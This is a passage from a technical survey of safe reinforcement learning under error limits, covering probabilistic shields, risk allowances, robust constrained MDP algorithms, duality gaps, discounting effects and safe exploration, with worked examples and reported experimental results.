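Since the planner may randomise, $V(s,b)$ is convex in $b$, and for interval MDPs each update is a linear program. It finds the best combination of allowances without listing all $101^{10}$ combinations of grid values that an action with ten possible next states would have. Each limit on another kind of error would add an allowance to the state and multiply the number of states again, so the hardness results for many limits still apply to this method.

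### Probabilistic shielding

A shield restricts which actions a learning agent may take during and after training. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds one from the allowance rule for known probabilities. The agent maximises discounted reward, but the limit applies to the undiscounted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

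The shield first computes the bounds $\beta(s)$ by interval iteration. (The printed algorithm defines the least risk as a maximum over policies, but the definition in the text correctly uses a minimum.) The agent then learns in the enlarged model with any standard algorithm. In each state, it chooses the allowances for the next states and a mixture of actions that respects them. With a single risk limit, each corner of the set of permitted mixtures combines at most two actions, so the neural network only has to pick two actions, and a formula calculates the mixture.

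The guarantee holds from the first training run, even while the policy is poor, because the shield restricts every choice the agent makes. The guarantee limits the probability of an error in each run but not the total number of errors during training. With a limit of 0.01, an error may still occur in about one of every hundred training runs.

The main assumption is that the planner knows the safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities that affect the risk. Rewards and everything else may be unknown. In the Pacman experiment, for example, the shield needs a model of how the player and the ghost move, but not of the coins.

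| Task | States in the safety model | Error limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a data buffer from running empty without overusing the fast setting | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Cross a 9 × 9 grid with bombs | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Cross a 15 × 15 grid with bombs and changing goals | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Cross lava on a 20 × 20 grid (two versions) | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Collect coins and avoid a ghost in Pacman | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

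The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every task, during training and in the final tests. In the grid tasks, it reached or came close to the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield, and much more slowly in the lava task, where the direct path is too risky and the agent has to find the way around.

Two established methods for learning with constraints, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, appeared to learn the limits but did not find good policies in every task. With a much looser limit of 0.5, CPO succeeded in two tasks but needed more training than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in any of the tasks tested. The shielded agent had an advantage in this comparison because it started with the exact safety dynamics, while the other two methods had to learn the risks from experience.

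### Shields from estimated probabilities

The 2026 paper on robust shielding drops the assumption that the safety dynamics are known. The planner samples each action in a simulator, computes exact Clopper–Pearson intervals for the transition probabilities, and builds the shield from the resulting interval MDP. The guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% for the whole model in the experiments.

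The experiments used two versions each of the buffer, bomb and Pacman tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy could meet the limit in every model, so the planner could not build a shield. With more samples, the robust shields met the required safety level, and their reward approached that of a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from the nominal model earned high rewards but often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate.

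These results are evidence against relying on the nominal model, but they test the robust guarantee only roughly, so the main support for the robust shield is the proof. Each evaluation used 15 runs, averaged over three repetitions of the training. A policy with an error probability of 0.10 completes 15 runs without an error 21% of the time.

### Why a fixed threshold is not enough

Many shields don't track allowances and apply the same threshold in every state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds an interval MDP from a fixed data set. Its shield permits an action if the agent could still keep the worst-case risk from then on below the threshold. The shield ignores risks already taken, to keep the computation manageable.

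This can let the total risk far exceed the threshold. Suppose a robot must make ten moves, each with a fast or a safe action. The fast action has an error probability of 0.04, and the threshold is 0.05. Every fast action passes the test, because the robot could take safe actions from then on. But a robot that takes ten fast actions has an error probability of 0.34. With allowances, the first fast action would leave only 0.01, too little for a second. On four benchmarks, the shield by Galesloot and colleagues prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved the reward, but its guarantee does not limit the error probability of a whole run.

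A fixed threshold can also keep a learning algorithm from settling on a policy. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) give an example in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses between left and right, may return to the same choice later, and must keep its error probability within a limit of 0.85. Going left once and right from then on has an error probability of 0.82, so going left appears to meet the limit. But a stationary policy that goes left every time has an error probability of 0.89. The algorithm then switches to right, finds that left appears to meet the limit again, and alternates forever.

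Their remedy adds up the constraints from earlier rounds, so an action that has failed once stays excluded. The agent then always goes right, with an error probability of 0.59. With allowances, the agent could use more of the permitted risk by going left the first time. If it comes back to the choice, its allowance is 0.71. Going left again would need at least 0.82, so it has to go right at least part of the time.

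Shields that permit a fixed set of actions in each state can lose reward for a similar reason. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier shield for interval MDPs, from *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024), as sound but overly conservative. The 2024 paper calls its shield minimally invasive and reports that 100% of the shielded runs were safe, with an error limit of 0.05. That result fits the criticism, because the runs used almost none of the permitted risk. In the corridor example, a fixed set of actions would have to exclude the short corridor, while allowances let the robot take it with probability 0.231.

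### Local constraints from safety formulas

Some safety requirements contain one probability inside another. For example, an operator may require that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot always stays in states from which its chance of avoiding an accident is at least 0.6. PCTL, a logic for statements about probabilities and time, can express such requirements.

Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, turn these formulas into local constraints. For each probability in the formula, they add to the state a counter that holds a promised lower bound on that probability. The policy chooses new counters for each next state, and their average must be at least the current counter. Additional yes-or-no entries record which parts of the formula the state is supposed to satisfy. A "yes" for "the chance of avoiding an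 accident is at least 0.6" requires a counter of at least 0.6.

For a plain limit on the error probability, the counter is 1 minus the allowance, and the constraint is the same as before. The general theorem, also proved by induction, shows that if all local constraints hold, every promise is true.

The theorem covers only safety formulas, whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. The same constraints could not guarantee that a robot reaches its goal. A robot could wait forever with its promised probability of success set to 1 at every step, and each promised value would be consistent with the next.

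Nested requirements can rule out the safest policy while allowing a less safe one. In one example, the policy must have a probability of at least 7/12 of staying in states from which the chance of avoiding an error is at least 7/12. The safest policy avoids errors with probability 3/4 but stays in such states with probability only 1/2, so it fails the requirement. A less safe policy satisfies the requirement because it stays in them with probability 2/3.

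For a subset of these formulas, Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy whenever some policy satisfies the formula with every probability threshold raised slightly. They tested it on two small grids where the ground gets more slippery towards the left. On the first, a 7 × 7 grid divided by a wall, the robot chose the right-hand corridor, which had a higher average risk of an accident but a lower chance of leading to very risky positions. On the second, the trade-off curve was not convex, so the planner could not safely interpolate between points on the curve.

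The algorithm assumes known probabilities and does not minimise cost. An extension to rectangular ambiguity sets would replace the average of each counter with its lowest value over the set. The induction would still prove every promise true. This step is derived here and is not a result in the paper, and it does not show that the algorithm would still find a policy whenever one exists.

### A budget for every run: Sauté RL

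The earlier *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also enlarges the state, but it limits the total safety cost of every run. After a step with safety cost $l$, the remaining budget $z$ becomes $(z-l)/\gamma_l$, where $\gamma_l$ is the discount factor for safety costs. Once the budget is negative, the agent incurs an infinite cost at every step, so any policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability 1.

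This kind of budget cannot express a limit of 5% on the error probability. If an error counts as 1, a budget of 0.05 rules out every action that could lead to an error, because a single error exceeds the budget. Allowances avoid this because the policy can give an unlikely error state an allowance of 1 and balance it with lower allowances for other states.

In practice, Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite cost with a finite penalty, and the guarantee holds only as the penalty approaches infinity. In a test with a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that broke the limit. Penalties of 10,000 and above produced more outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems. In a pendulum task, all evaluated runs stayed within the budget, but a few exceeded it in the more complex Safety Gym environment. The method does not prevent violations during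 training.

Keeping the budget in the state lets one policy serve many limits. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent with random initial budgets between 5 and 100, and the agent then kept to budgets of 40 and 80 without further training.

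## What do convex-programming and policy-gradient methods guarantee?

Budgets and allowances multiply the number of states, which can make a large model unmanageable. Another group of methods leaves the states as they are and adjusts the action probabilities of a stationary policy directly. Policy-gradient methods do this in small steps in the direction that improves the policy fastest, and they also work when a neural network represents the policy. However, a stationary policy cannot use memory, which allowed a much lower guaranteed cost in the example of the crowd and the hall. Most of the theory also uses discounted totals, which are a problem for an error limit.

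### Multipliers and the duality gap

The classical way to handle a limit is to form a Lagrangian, which adds the excess over the limit to the cost at a penalty rate $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \sup_{P} C(\pi,P) + \lambda\Big(\sup_{P} R(\pi,P) - \delta\Big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the lowest value of $L$ over all policies is a lower bound on the cost the planner can guarantee, because the second term is never positive for a policy that satisfies the limit. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the highest bound. Strong duality holds if the highest bound equals the lowest guaranteed cost. Primal-dual algorithms rely on strong duality when they alternate between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and raising $\lambda$ if the policy exceeds the limit.

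When the transition probabilities are known, strong duality holds because the achievable pairs of error probability and cost form a convex set. In the corridor example, $\lambda = 88.9$ gives a bound of $2 + 88.9 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 6.44$, which equals the optimal cost.

With an ambiguity set, each quantity has its own worst-case model, and the pairs of worst-case values that stationary policies can achieve may not form a convex set. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove with a two-state example that strong duality can then fail. Think of the states as a machine that is either running or in maintenance. At each running step, the planner can try to send the machine to maintenance, which lasts one step. The attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Each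 running step earns 1, the discount factor is 0.5, and the discounted number of maintenance steps must be at least 0.1. (The paper's own threshold of 1 is impossible to meet, since the worst-case number is at most 2/9.)

Maintenance is rarest if attempts seldom succeed, but earnings are lowest if attempts often succeed. If a stationary policy guarantees $v$ maintenance steps, its worst-case earnings are

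$$2 - \frac{3v}{1+v}.$$

For $v = 0.1$ this is 1.727, the best that a stationary policy can guarantee, while the dual problem gives 1.755. The curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, which correspond to never trying and always trying. At the best penalty rate, these two extremes score equally well, and the policy the planner needs scores worse than either. If the success probability were known, the earnings would be $2 - v$, a straight line, and there would be no gap between the two values.

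The gap comes from the restriction to stationary policies. Suppose the planner instead chooses at random once, at the start, to always try (with probability 0.45) or never try. This guarantees 0.1 maintenance steps and earnings of 1.755, which closes the gap. Mixing policies this way works in general because the worst case of a mixture is at most the average of the worst cases of the policies in it. Allowing mixtures therefore makes the problem convex, and strong duality follows if some policy satisfies the limit strictly. The problem is still not easy, because the planner has to find good policies to mix.

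A duality gap removes the usual reason to expect primal-dual algorithms to find the best policy, but Ma and colleagues also point out that it doesn't prove the algorithms fail to converge.

### The epigraph form

Toshinori Kitamura, Tadashi Kozuno and colleagues avoided the multiplier in a 2025 paper, *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. The idea is to guess a cost $\kappa$ and measure how far a policy exceeds whichever limit it misses by more:

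$$F_\kappa(\pi) = \max\Big\{\sup_{P} C(\pi,P) - \kappa,\;\; \sup_{P} R(\pi,P) - \delta\Big\}.$$

If some policy makes $F_\kappa$ zero or negative, the planner can guarantee the cost $\kappa$ and tries a lower $\kappa$. Otherwise it tries a higher one. The smallest $\kappa$ it can guarantee is the robust optimum, even if there is a duality gap. In the corridor example, this value is 8.15, and taking the short corridor with probability 0.231 makes both terms zero.

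For each guess, the algorithm minimises $F_\kappa$ by projected subgradient descent. At each step, it finds the larger of the two excesses and the model that causes it, then changes the action probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces this excess fastest. It uses subgradients because $F_\kappa$ can have kinks where the worst-case model changes. The 2025 paper claimed that the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps.

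That claim depends on subgradient dominance, a property that ensures a policy is optimal if no small change improves it. Wang, Ho and Petrik had claimed in 2023 that robust MDPs with a single cost have this property for every compact ambiguity set.

### A policy that descent cannot leave

Kitamura and colleagues refuted both claims in 2026 with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible models. Each action taken in state $s_+$ has a cost of 1, and all other actions have a cost of 0. In the first model, action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ from both $s_1$ and $s_2$. Action $a_2$ leads from $s_1$ to $s_+$ and from $s_2$ back to $s_2$. Both actions lead from $s_+$ to $s_2$. The second model swaps the roles of $s_1$ and $s_2$. The run starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

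A policy that always uses $a_1$ incurs a cost only if the run starts in $s_+$, so its cost is 0.1. A policy that always uses $a_2$ also passes through $s_+$ once if the run starts in the wrong state, so its cost is $0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.505$ in either model.

Yet no small change improves the second policy. If it uses $a_1$ in $s_1$ with probability 0.01, its cost in the first model falls slightly, to 0.5046. But in the second model, $s_1$ is the state where $a_2$ is safe. Leaving it leads repeatedly through $s_2$ to $s_+$ and back, which raises the cost in that model to 0.577, above the previous worst case. Small changes in $s_2$, or in both states at once, also raise the worst-case cost. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if descent starts at this policy with a small enough step size $\eta$, no action probability ever moves by more than $3\eta$.

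They also locate the errors in the earlier proofs. The 2023 proof bounds a nonnegative quantity by a nonpositive one. The proof in the epigraph paper overlooks the case where several models are equally bad. Each model may give a direction that improves the policy, but these directions can average to zero, and descent then stops. An erratum to the epigraph paper had already acknowledged the errors in both proofs but gave no counterexample.

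The correction removes the guarantee of a global optimum for general ambiguity sets. It also removes the epigraph method's guarantee, even with rectangular sets, because finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the number of limits can grow.

#### When descent does work

Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient dominance holds under either of two conditions, provided that the run can start in any state:

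- For each policy, only one set of transition probabilities is the worst.
- For each policy, one of the worst models gives the highest future cost for every state and action at once.

The first condition holds if only the costs are uncertain, or if a suitable extra term in the objective makes the worst-case model unique. The second holds if there is a single cost and the uncertainty set is rectangular. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that dominance holds for all s-rectangular sets, but the question is still open.

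Under these conditions, the rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ is correct, but the bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The theorem therefore gives little information about how long a real computation takes.

Neither condition covers a planner with two limits. Where both limits bind, $F_\kappa$ has one worst model for cost and another for error, and the policy changes that reduce worst-case cost may conflict with those that reduce worst-case error. The epigraph form still restates the problem exactly, but there is no longer a proof that descent solves it. Like the weighted sums, it can still supply candidate policies for the planner to check.

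### Switching between cost and limits

Ma and colleagues developed a method called Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which also works without multipliers. It maximises a worst-case reward while keeping other worst-case totals above their thresholds. In each round, it evaluates the worst case of every quantity separately and then follows one of three rules:

1. If the policy meets every threshold to within a tolerance and its reward is close to the best recorded so far, save the policy and record its reward as the new target.
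2. If the policy misses a threshold by more than the tolerance, improve that quantity.
3. If only the reward falls short of the target, improve the reward.

An improvement multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its worst-case value:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q_i(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the worst-case total of quantity $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ is the step size. As printed, the first rule leaves the policy unchanged, so it would apply in every later round and learning would stop. To work, it also has to improve the reward, as the older method CRPO does.

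The convergence theorem makes three assumptions: the estimates of the worst-case values are accurate, every state keeps a minimum probability of being visited in the worst-case model, and any two models in the set differ by at most $w$ in total variation distance, which is half the $L_1$ distance. After $T$ rounds, the expected shortfall in reward is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + w,$$

and the policy may miss its thresholds by a similar amount. The first term shrinks with more computing, but the second never does. The original version of the paper left out $w$. Readers, among them Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura, commented on the draft in an open review, and the discussion exposed an error in the proof.

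The theorem doesn't rely on subgradient dominance. The 2026 counterexample doesn't contradict it, because the two models in that example differ completely, so $w = 1$ and the bound allows a poor result. But the term $w$ makes the robust guarantee much less useful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that plans only for the nominal model should have the same kind of bound. In the corridor example, such an algorithm's policy broke the error limit in the worst case.

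The experiments suggest that RRPO does better in practice than its theorem guarantees. On a 4-by-6 grid, the limit on the discounted cost of hitting obstacles or leaving the grid was 0.2. The robot always moved as intended in training but sometimes slipped in the tests. RRPO learned the longer, safer path, while the non-robust CRPO learned the shortest one. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06, RRPO broke the speed limit much less than CRPO after the gravity parameter rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both results mainly show that planning for uncertainty works better than ignoring it. In a third test, with a simulated running robot, the competing methods were also robust. A policy-gradient method without limits scored highest but used too much energy, and RRPO outperformed a primal-dual method within the energy limit.

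### Mirror descent against one adversary

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the multipliers and trains an adversary alongside the policy. In each round, the policy takes several steps to lower the weighted sum of its cost and its excesses over the limits, the adversary changes the transition probabilities to raise the same sum, and the multipliers grow for any limit that the policy breaks in the adversary's model. Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent that measures a step's size by how much it changes a probability distribution.

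Because a single adversary maximizes the whole sum, the method can miss the worst model for a particular limit. Suppose a robot can use a safe action, which costs 3, or a risky one with an error probability $e$ between 0.05 and 0.15 and a cost of $3 - 10e$. The limit on the error probability is 0.10. With a small multiplier, the adversary maximizes the sum by choosing $e = 0.05$, where the risky action costs 2.5. The robot then always takes the risky action. The limit is satisfied in the adversary's model, so the multiplier doesn't grow. But in another model in the set, the error probability is 0.15, which exceeds the limit. Under the robust optimal policy, the robot takes the risky action only two thirds of the time.

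The theorem about the limits has the same weakness. It bounds the average excess over all rounds, with each round's excess measured in the model the adversary had found at the time. It doesn't bound the excess in every model or identify a final policy.

Bossens and Nitanda derive a zero duality gap from Slater's condition, which in their version requires that for every model some policy stays strictly within the limits. The maintenance example meets this condition and still has a gap. With one shared model the gap is even larger, because running and maintenance steps always add up to 2. At a penalty rate of 1, every policy then has the value 1.9 in every model. No other rate gives a tighter bound, but the best stationary policy guarantees only 1.727.

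| Setting | Claimed rate after $T$ steps or samples |
|---|---|
| Exact values and gradients | $1/T$ |
| The same, with a bonus for random choices | $e^{-T}$, towards the optimum of the altered problem |
| Values estimated from samples | $T^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors |

The proof of the first rate has a gap. It uses a lemma from a 2024 paper by Wang and Petrik that any policy could have come from $k$ steps of ordinary gradient descent in a fixed model, given the right starting point. The proof then applies the known error bound for gradient descent, which shrinks as $1/k$, to the current policy. But the lemma holds for every policy and every $k$, so the same argument would show that even the untrained policy is optimal. The constant in the bound must therefore depend on that starting point, so the result is not a rate for the algorithm itself.

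The rate for estimated values has a different proof, but it requires an extremely small ambiguity set. The $L_1$ radius may be at most of order

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^4}{2\gamma^2 m \ln A}$$

with $m$ limits and $A$ actions. For one limit, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, up to a constant factor. No realistic amount of data would produce such a small set.

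The 2026 counterexample does not apply directly to this method, because Bossens and Nitanda assume rectangular or s-rectangular sets, and the counterexample's two models form neither. When the multipliers are fixed and the set is rectangular, the second condition of Kitamura and colleagues rules out false optima. If the set is s-rectangular instead, whether false optima can occur is an open question.

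Bossens and Nitanda trained a cart to balance a pole while keeping its average speed below a limit, and tested it under 176 combinations of distortion level and direction. They scored each policy by its reward minus a large multiple of its excess over the limit, and gave credit for staying below it.

| Method, all with multipliers | Mean after 20,000 steps | Lowest after 20,000 | Mean after 200,000 | Lowest after 200,000 |
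|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust mirror descent, augmented multipliers | 107.6 | 68.1 | 106.8 | 42.0 |
| The same without an adversary | 104.9 | 32.3 | 95.5 | −19.9 |
| Robust PPO, an established method | −12.2 | −376.9 | 84.2 | −28.9 |
| A slower mirror-descent method without an adversary | −247.3 | −383.7 | 97.4 | 72.0 |

Mirror descent learned quickly, and training against an adversary improved its lowest score. After long training, however, a method trained without an adversary had the best lowest score. In an inventory task, the best methods with and without an adversary both scored about −837 after 400,000 steps. Even the best policies exceeded the limit in the tests after 16,000 steps.

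### A convex program for each worst case

Varagapriya instead solves the whole problem with a general-purpose solver. Each transition probability is the sum of an observed value and an unknown deviation. For each state, the deviations must satisfy linear inequalities and second-order cone constraints, which can describe ellipsoids, for example. The set of allowed deviations is s-rectangular, so deviations may be linked within a state but not across states. An earlier formulation required the matrix of deviations to have rank 1, which is much more restrictive.

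For a fixed policy, the worst-case discounted cost is a complicated function of the deviations. Varagapriya replaces each deviation by its product with the discounted number of visits to the state. This turns finding the worst case into a second-order cone program, a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently. Each limit has its own program and variables, so cost and error can have different worst-case models.

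For a fixed policy, strong duality turns each worst-case maximisation over models into a minimisation. The planner must also choose the policy, so the minimisations are combined with that choice in a single problem. This problem is not convex because it contains products of action probabilities and dual variables. The formulation also assumes that the visits to every state are positive, which is true if the run can start in any state. Its optimum is the best stationary policy, which Varagapriya notes may not be the best policy overall.

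A global solver returns a lower and an upper bound on the optimal cost, and the upper bound comes from a policy that satisfies the limits in every model. If a planner stops the solver early, that policy may not be optimal, but it still satisfies the limits, apart from numerical error. This guarantee is stronger than any that the policy-gradient methods provide, and the 2026 correction doesn't affect it.

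The difficulty is computing time. In the main test, the owner of a seven-state machine decides when to repair it, subject to a limit on the opportunity cost. A parameter $\sigma$ scales the permitted deviations.

| $\sigma$ | Guaranteed cost | Gap between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.71 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 107.93 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 122.52 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 137.53 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 157.80 to 160.05 | 1.4% |
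| 0.3 | No policy respects the limit | |

These results use a four-hour time limit and only linear constraints. Adding an ellipsoid to the set often left gaps of 10 to 18%. With 25 states and a two-hour limit, the gaps ranged from 5% to 88%, and only one was below 10%. The exact formulation is therefore practical only for very small models.

### How many samples are enough?

The methods above assume that the planner can compute or accurately estimate worst-case values. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) instead count the samples that the whole procedure needs. Each run lasts $H$ steps, and the planner can sample any state and action in a simulator of the nominal model. The ambiguity set is a ball of given radius around that model. It represents the difference between the simulator and the real system, so it doesn't shrink as the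 planner collects more data.

Their algorithm returns to budget states, because they show that a policy which looks only at the current state can be suboptimal with two worst cases. It works backwards from the last step. For each state and remaining budget, it computes the worst-case reward and the worst-case total of the limited quantity for each action, then solves a small linear program for the best mixture of actions. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples is of order

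$$\frac{S\,A\,H^5}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the policy then exceeds its limit by at most $\varepsilon$ in expectation, even against dynamic nature. This count applies to balls in total variation distance, and other distances add further factors. The budgets barely affect it because the costs are known, so the planner can reuse the same samples for every budget. Computing time does grow with the number of budgets.

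With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 13 trillion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Like most such bounds, it describes how the number of samples grows and is not a practical recommendation.

The reward guarantee compares the policy only with policies that meet the threshold on every possible run, and it assumes that such a policy exists. For a limit on the error probability, these are the policies that never cause an error, as with the budgets of Sauté RL. The corridor example has no such policy, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the uncertainty set is a ball in total variation distance, nature can move some probability to any state, including an error state, so in many models there is no policy that never causes an error.

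The algorithm is less strict than this comparison, since its linear program limits only an average. In one example, planning only with actions that are safe on every run yields no reward, while the algorithm yields 0.5 and still satisfies the limit on the worst-case expectation. It is an open question whether a similar number of samples is enough to match the best policy under that limit.

### What discounting does to an error limit

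Ganguly and Ghosh count every step of a run in full. The other methods discount, and their theorems then limit the quantity

$$R_\gamma(\pi,P) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits^{\pi,P}[\text{the action at step } t \text{ causes an error}],$$

which is smaller than the true error probability unless all errors happen at the very first step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error at step 100 counts as 0.37 and one at step 200 as 0.13.

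Suppose a robot has an error with probability 0.001 at each step, and the limit is 0.10.

| Length of the run | True error probability | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.095 | 0.061 |
| 300 steps | 0.259 | 0.088 |
| No end | 1 | 0.091 |

An error is certain on the endless patrol, but the discounted risk stays below the limit. Discounting also favors delay, because the robot can halve its discounted risk by waiting 69 steps before a dangerous action, even though waiting doesn't lower the probability of an error.

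If no run lasts longer than $N$ steps, every error counts for at least $\gamma^{N-1}$, and therefore

$$R(\pi,P) \;\le\; \gamma^{-(N-1)}\,R_\gamma(\pi,P).$$

If every run lasts at most $N$ steps, the planner can keep the true error probability at or below $\delta$ by limiting the discounted value to $\gamma^{N-1}\delta$. If some runs may last longer, the planner adds the worst-case probability of a run lasting more than $N$ steps to the upper bound on the error probability. Both corrections hold in every model, so they also work for an ambiguity set.

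The corrected limit can be very strict. For 300 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.10 becomes 0.005, which would exclude many acceptable policies whose errors happen early. A discount factor of 0.9999 reduces the limit only to 0.097, but the convergence bounds get worse as the discount factor approaches 1. In the bound for subgradient descent, the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$ grows from $10^{36}$ to $10^{72}$.

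If the planner instead sets a minimum probability of success, as Pan and colleagues do, discounting underestimates that probability and makes the constraint stricter. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and a required probability of 0.95, even a perfectly safe robot meets the constraint only if it reaches the goal within about five steps.

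## How can an agent learn the probabilities without breaking the limits?

An agent usually learns how dangerous an action is by taking it. Accidents in a simulator do no harm, but on a real robot, the 738 trials used to compute the interval for the short corridor would include about 74 accidents. Safe exploration means collecting such data while staying within the limits.

### Why every guarantee needs a safe starting point

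Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee an error probability of at most 0.05 from the first run onwards, as Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) also point out in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. Suppose a robot faces two corridors and knows nothing about either. In one possible model, the left corridor always leads to an accident and the right one never does; in another, the reverse is true. Whatever the robot does on its first run, its error probability is at least 0.5 in at least one of these models. With $m$ corridors, only one of them safe, this lower bound is $1-1/m$.

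Now suppose the robot knows that the error probability of the long corridor is at most 0.02, but still knows nothing about the short one. It can then take the short corridor occasionally. If $u$ is the current upper bound on the short corridor's error probability, the limit of 0.05 allows the robot to take it with probability

$$q = \frac{0.05-0.02}{u-0.02}.$$

| Trials of the short corridor | Accidents | Upper bound $u$ | Permitted share $q$ | Expected cost |
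|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 9.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.394 | 0.080 | 9.36 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.199 | 0.168 | 8.66 |

The upper bounds are exact one-sided bounds that hold with 95% confidence for a single check, so a robot that updates them after every run needs higher ones. Learning is slow at first, with about one trial in every 33 runs, and speeds up as the bound falls.

If the known corridor had an error probability of exactly 0.05, $q$ would be zero and the robot could never try the short corridor. A safe starting policy is therefore useful for exploration only if its error probability is strictly below the limit. The limit applies to the error probability calculated before the random choice, so on runs where the robot takes the short corridor, its risk is 0.10, which is above the limit.

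Other methods start from a set of states where the agent can safely stay, or from a way back to a safe place. An agent with none of these has to learn in a simulator, use data somebody else collected, or accept that it will sometimes break the limit early on.

### Learning only the costs

The problem is much easier if the agent knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only the costs. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) study a robot that knows how a janitor moves around a building but not how much fuel it will use on each floor surface. They compute a set of permitted actions for each state so that any policy using only these actions stays within the error limit. The robot can then explore freely within the set.

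Combining the actions of several safe policies doesn't always give a safe set. In an example from Junges and colleagues, the limit is 0.3 and the robot chooses between $a$ and $b$ in one state and between $c$ and $d$ in another. Only the combination of $a$ and $c$ breaks the limit, with an error probability of 0.36. The other three combinations are safe, but together they use every action, and permitting all four would also permit $a$ with $c$. The planner has to exclude either $a$ or $c$, and whichever it excludes may turn out to have the lower cost. They also prove that the number of such minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states.

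To find a safe set, they give each state $s$ a number $p(s)$, equal to 1 in error states, and require

$$p(s_0) \le \delta, \qquad p(s) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,p(s') \quad \text{for every permitted action } a .$$

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, chooses the permitted actions and the numbers together. Because the inequality holds for every permitted action, the limit holds even if the robot changes its policy during a run, as learning agents do.

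The robot learns the costs within the first set and finds the best policy there. The planner then excludes that policy and computes another set, and the process repeats. To get a lower bound on the cost, the planner ignores the error limit and assumes the smallest possible value for any cost that the robot has not yet observed. If a safe policy's cost equals this bound, the policy is optimal.

| Task | States | Error limit | Lowest safe cost | Best cost after the first set | Best cost at the end |
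|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 (2 sets) |
| Follow a line | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 717.1 | 716.5 (13 sets) |
| Explore and stay in contact, small | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 113.3 | 57.3 (3 sets) |
| Explore and stay in contact, large | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 163.1 | 78.2 (7 sets) |

The first set for the janitor task contained an optimal policy but took 813 seconds to compute. In the exploration tasks, the planner could not determine how close it was to the optimum. Its lower bound stayed below 0.5 because a robot that ignores safety can save almost all the energy by never communicating.

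In the experiments, the method permits or forbids whole actions, so it has the same drawback as shields with a fixed set of actions. Junges and colleagues describe an extension to randomised policies and leave unknown probabilities for future work.

### Learning the probabilities from a safe starting policy

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) let the agent learn the transition probabilities while it works. Each episode starts in the same state and ends when the agent reaches a goal or a forbidden state. An episode's length is random, but the agent knows it is at most $T$ steps. The agent maximises a known reward, and the probability of ending in a forbidden state must be at most $\delta$ in every episode.

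The agent also needs to know, for every state next to a forbidden one, an action that cannot lead directly into a forbidden state. The safe starting policy takes this action with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses among the remaining actions at random. Each step then has a risk of at most $1-q$, so the whole run has a risk of at most $T(1-q)$. This is within the limit if

$$q \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{T}.$$

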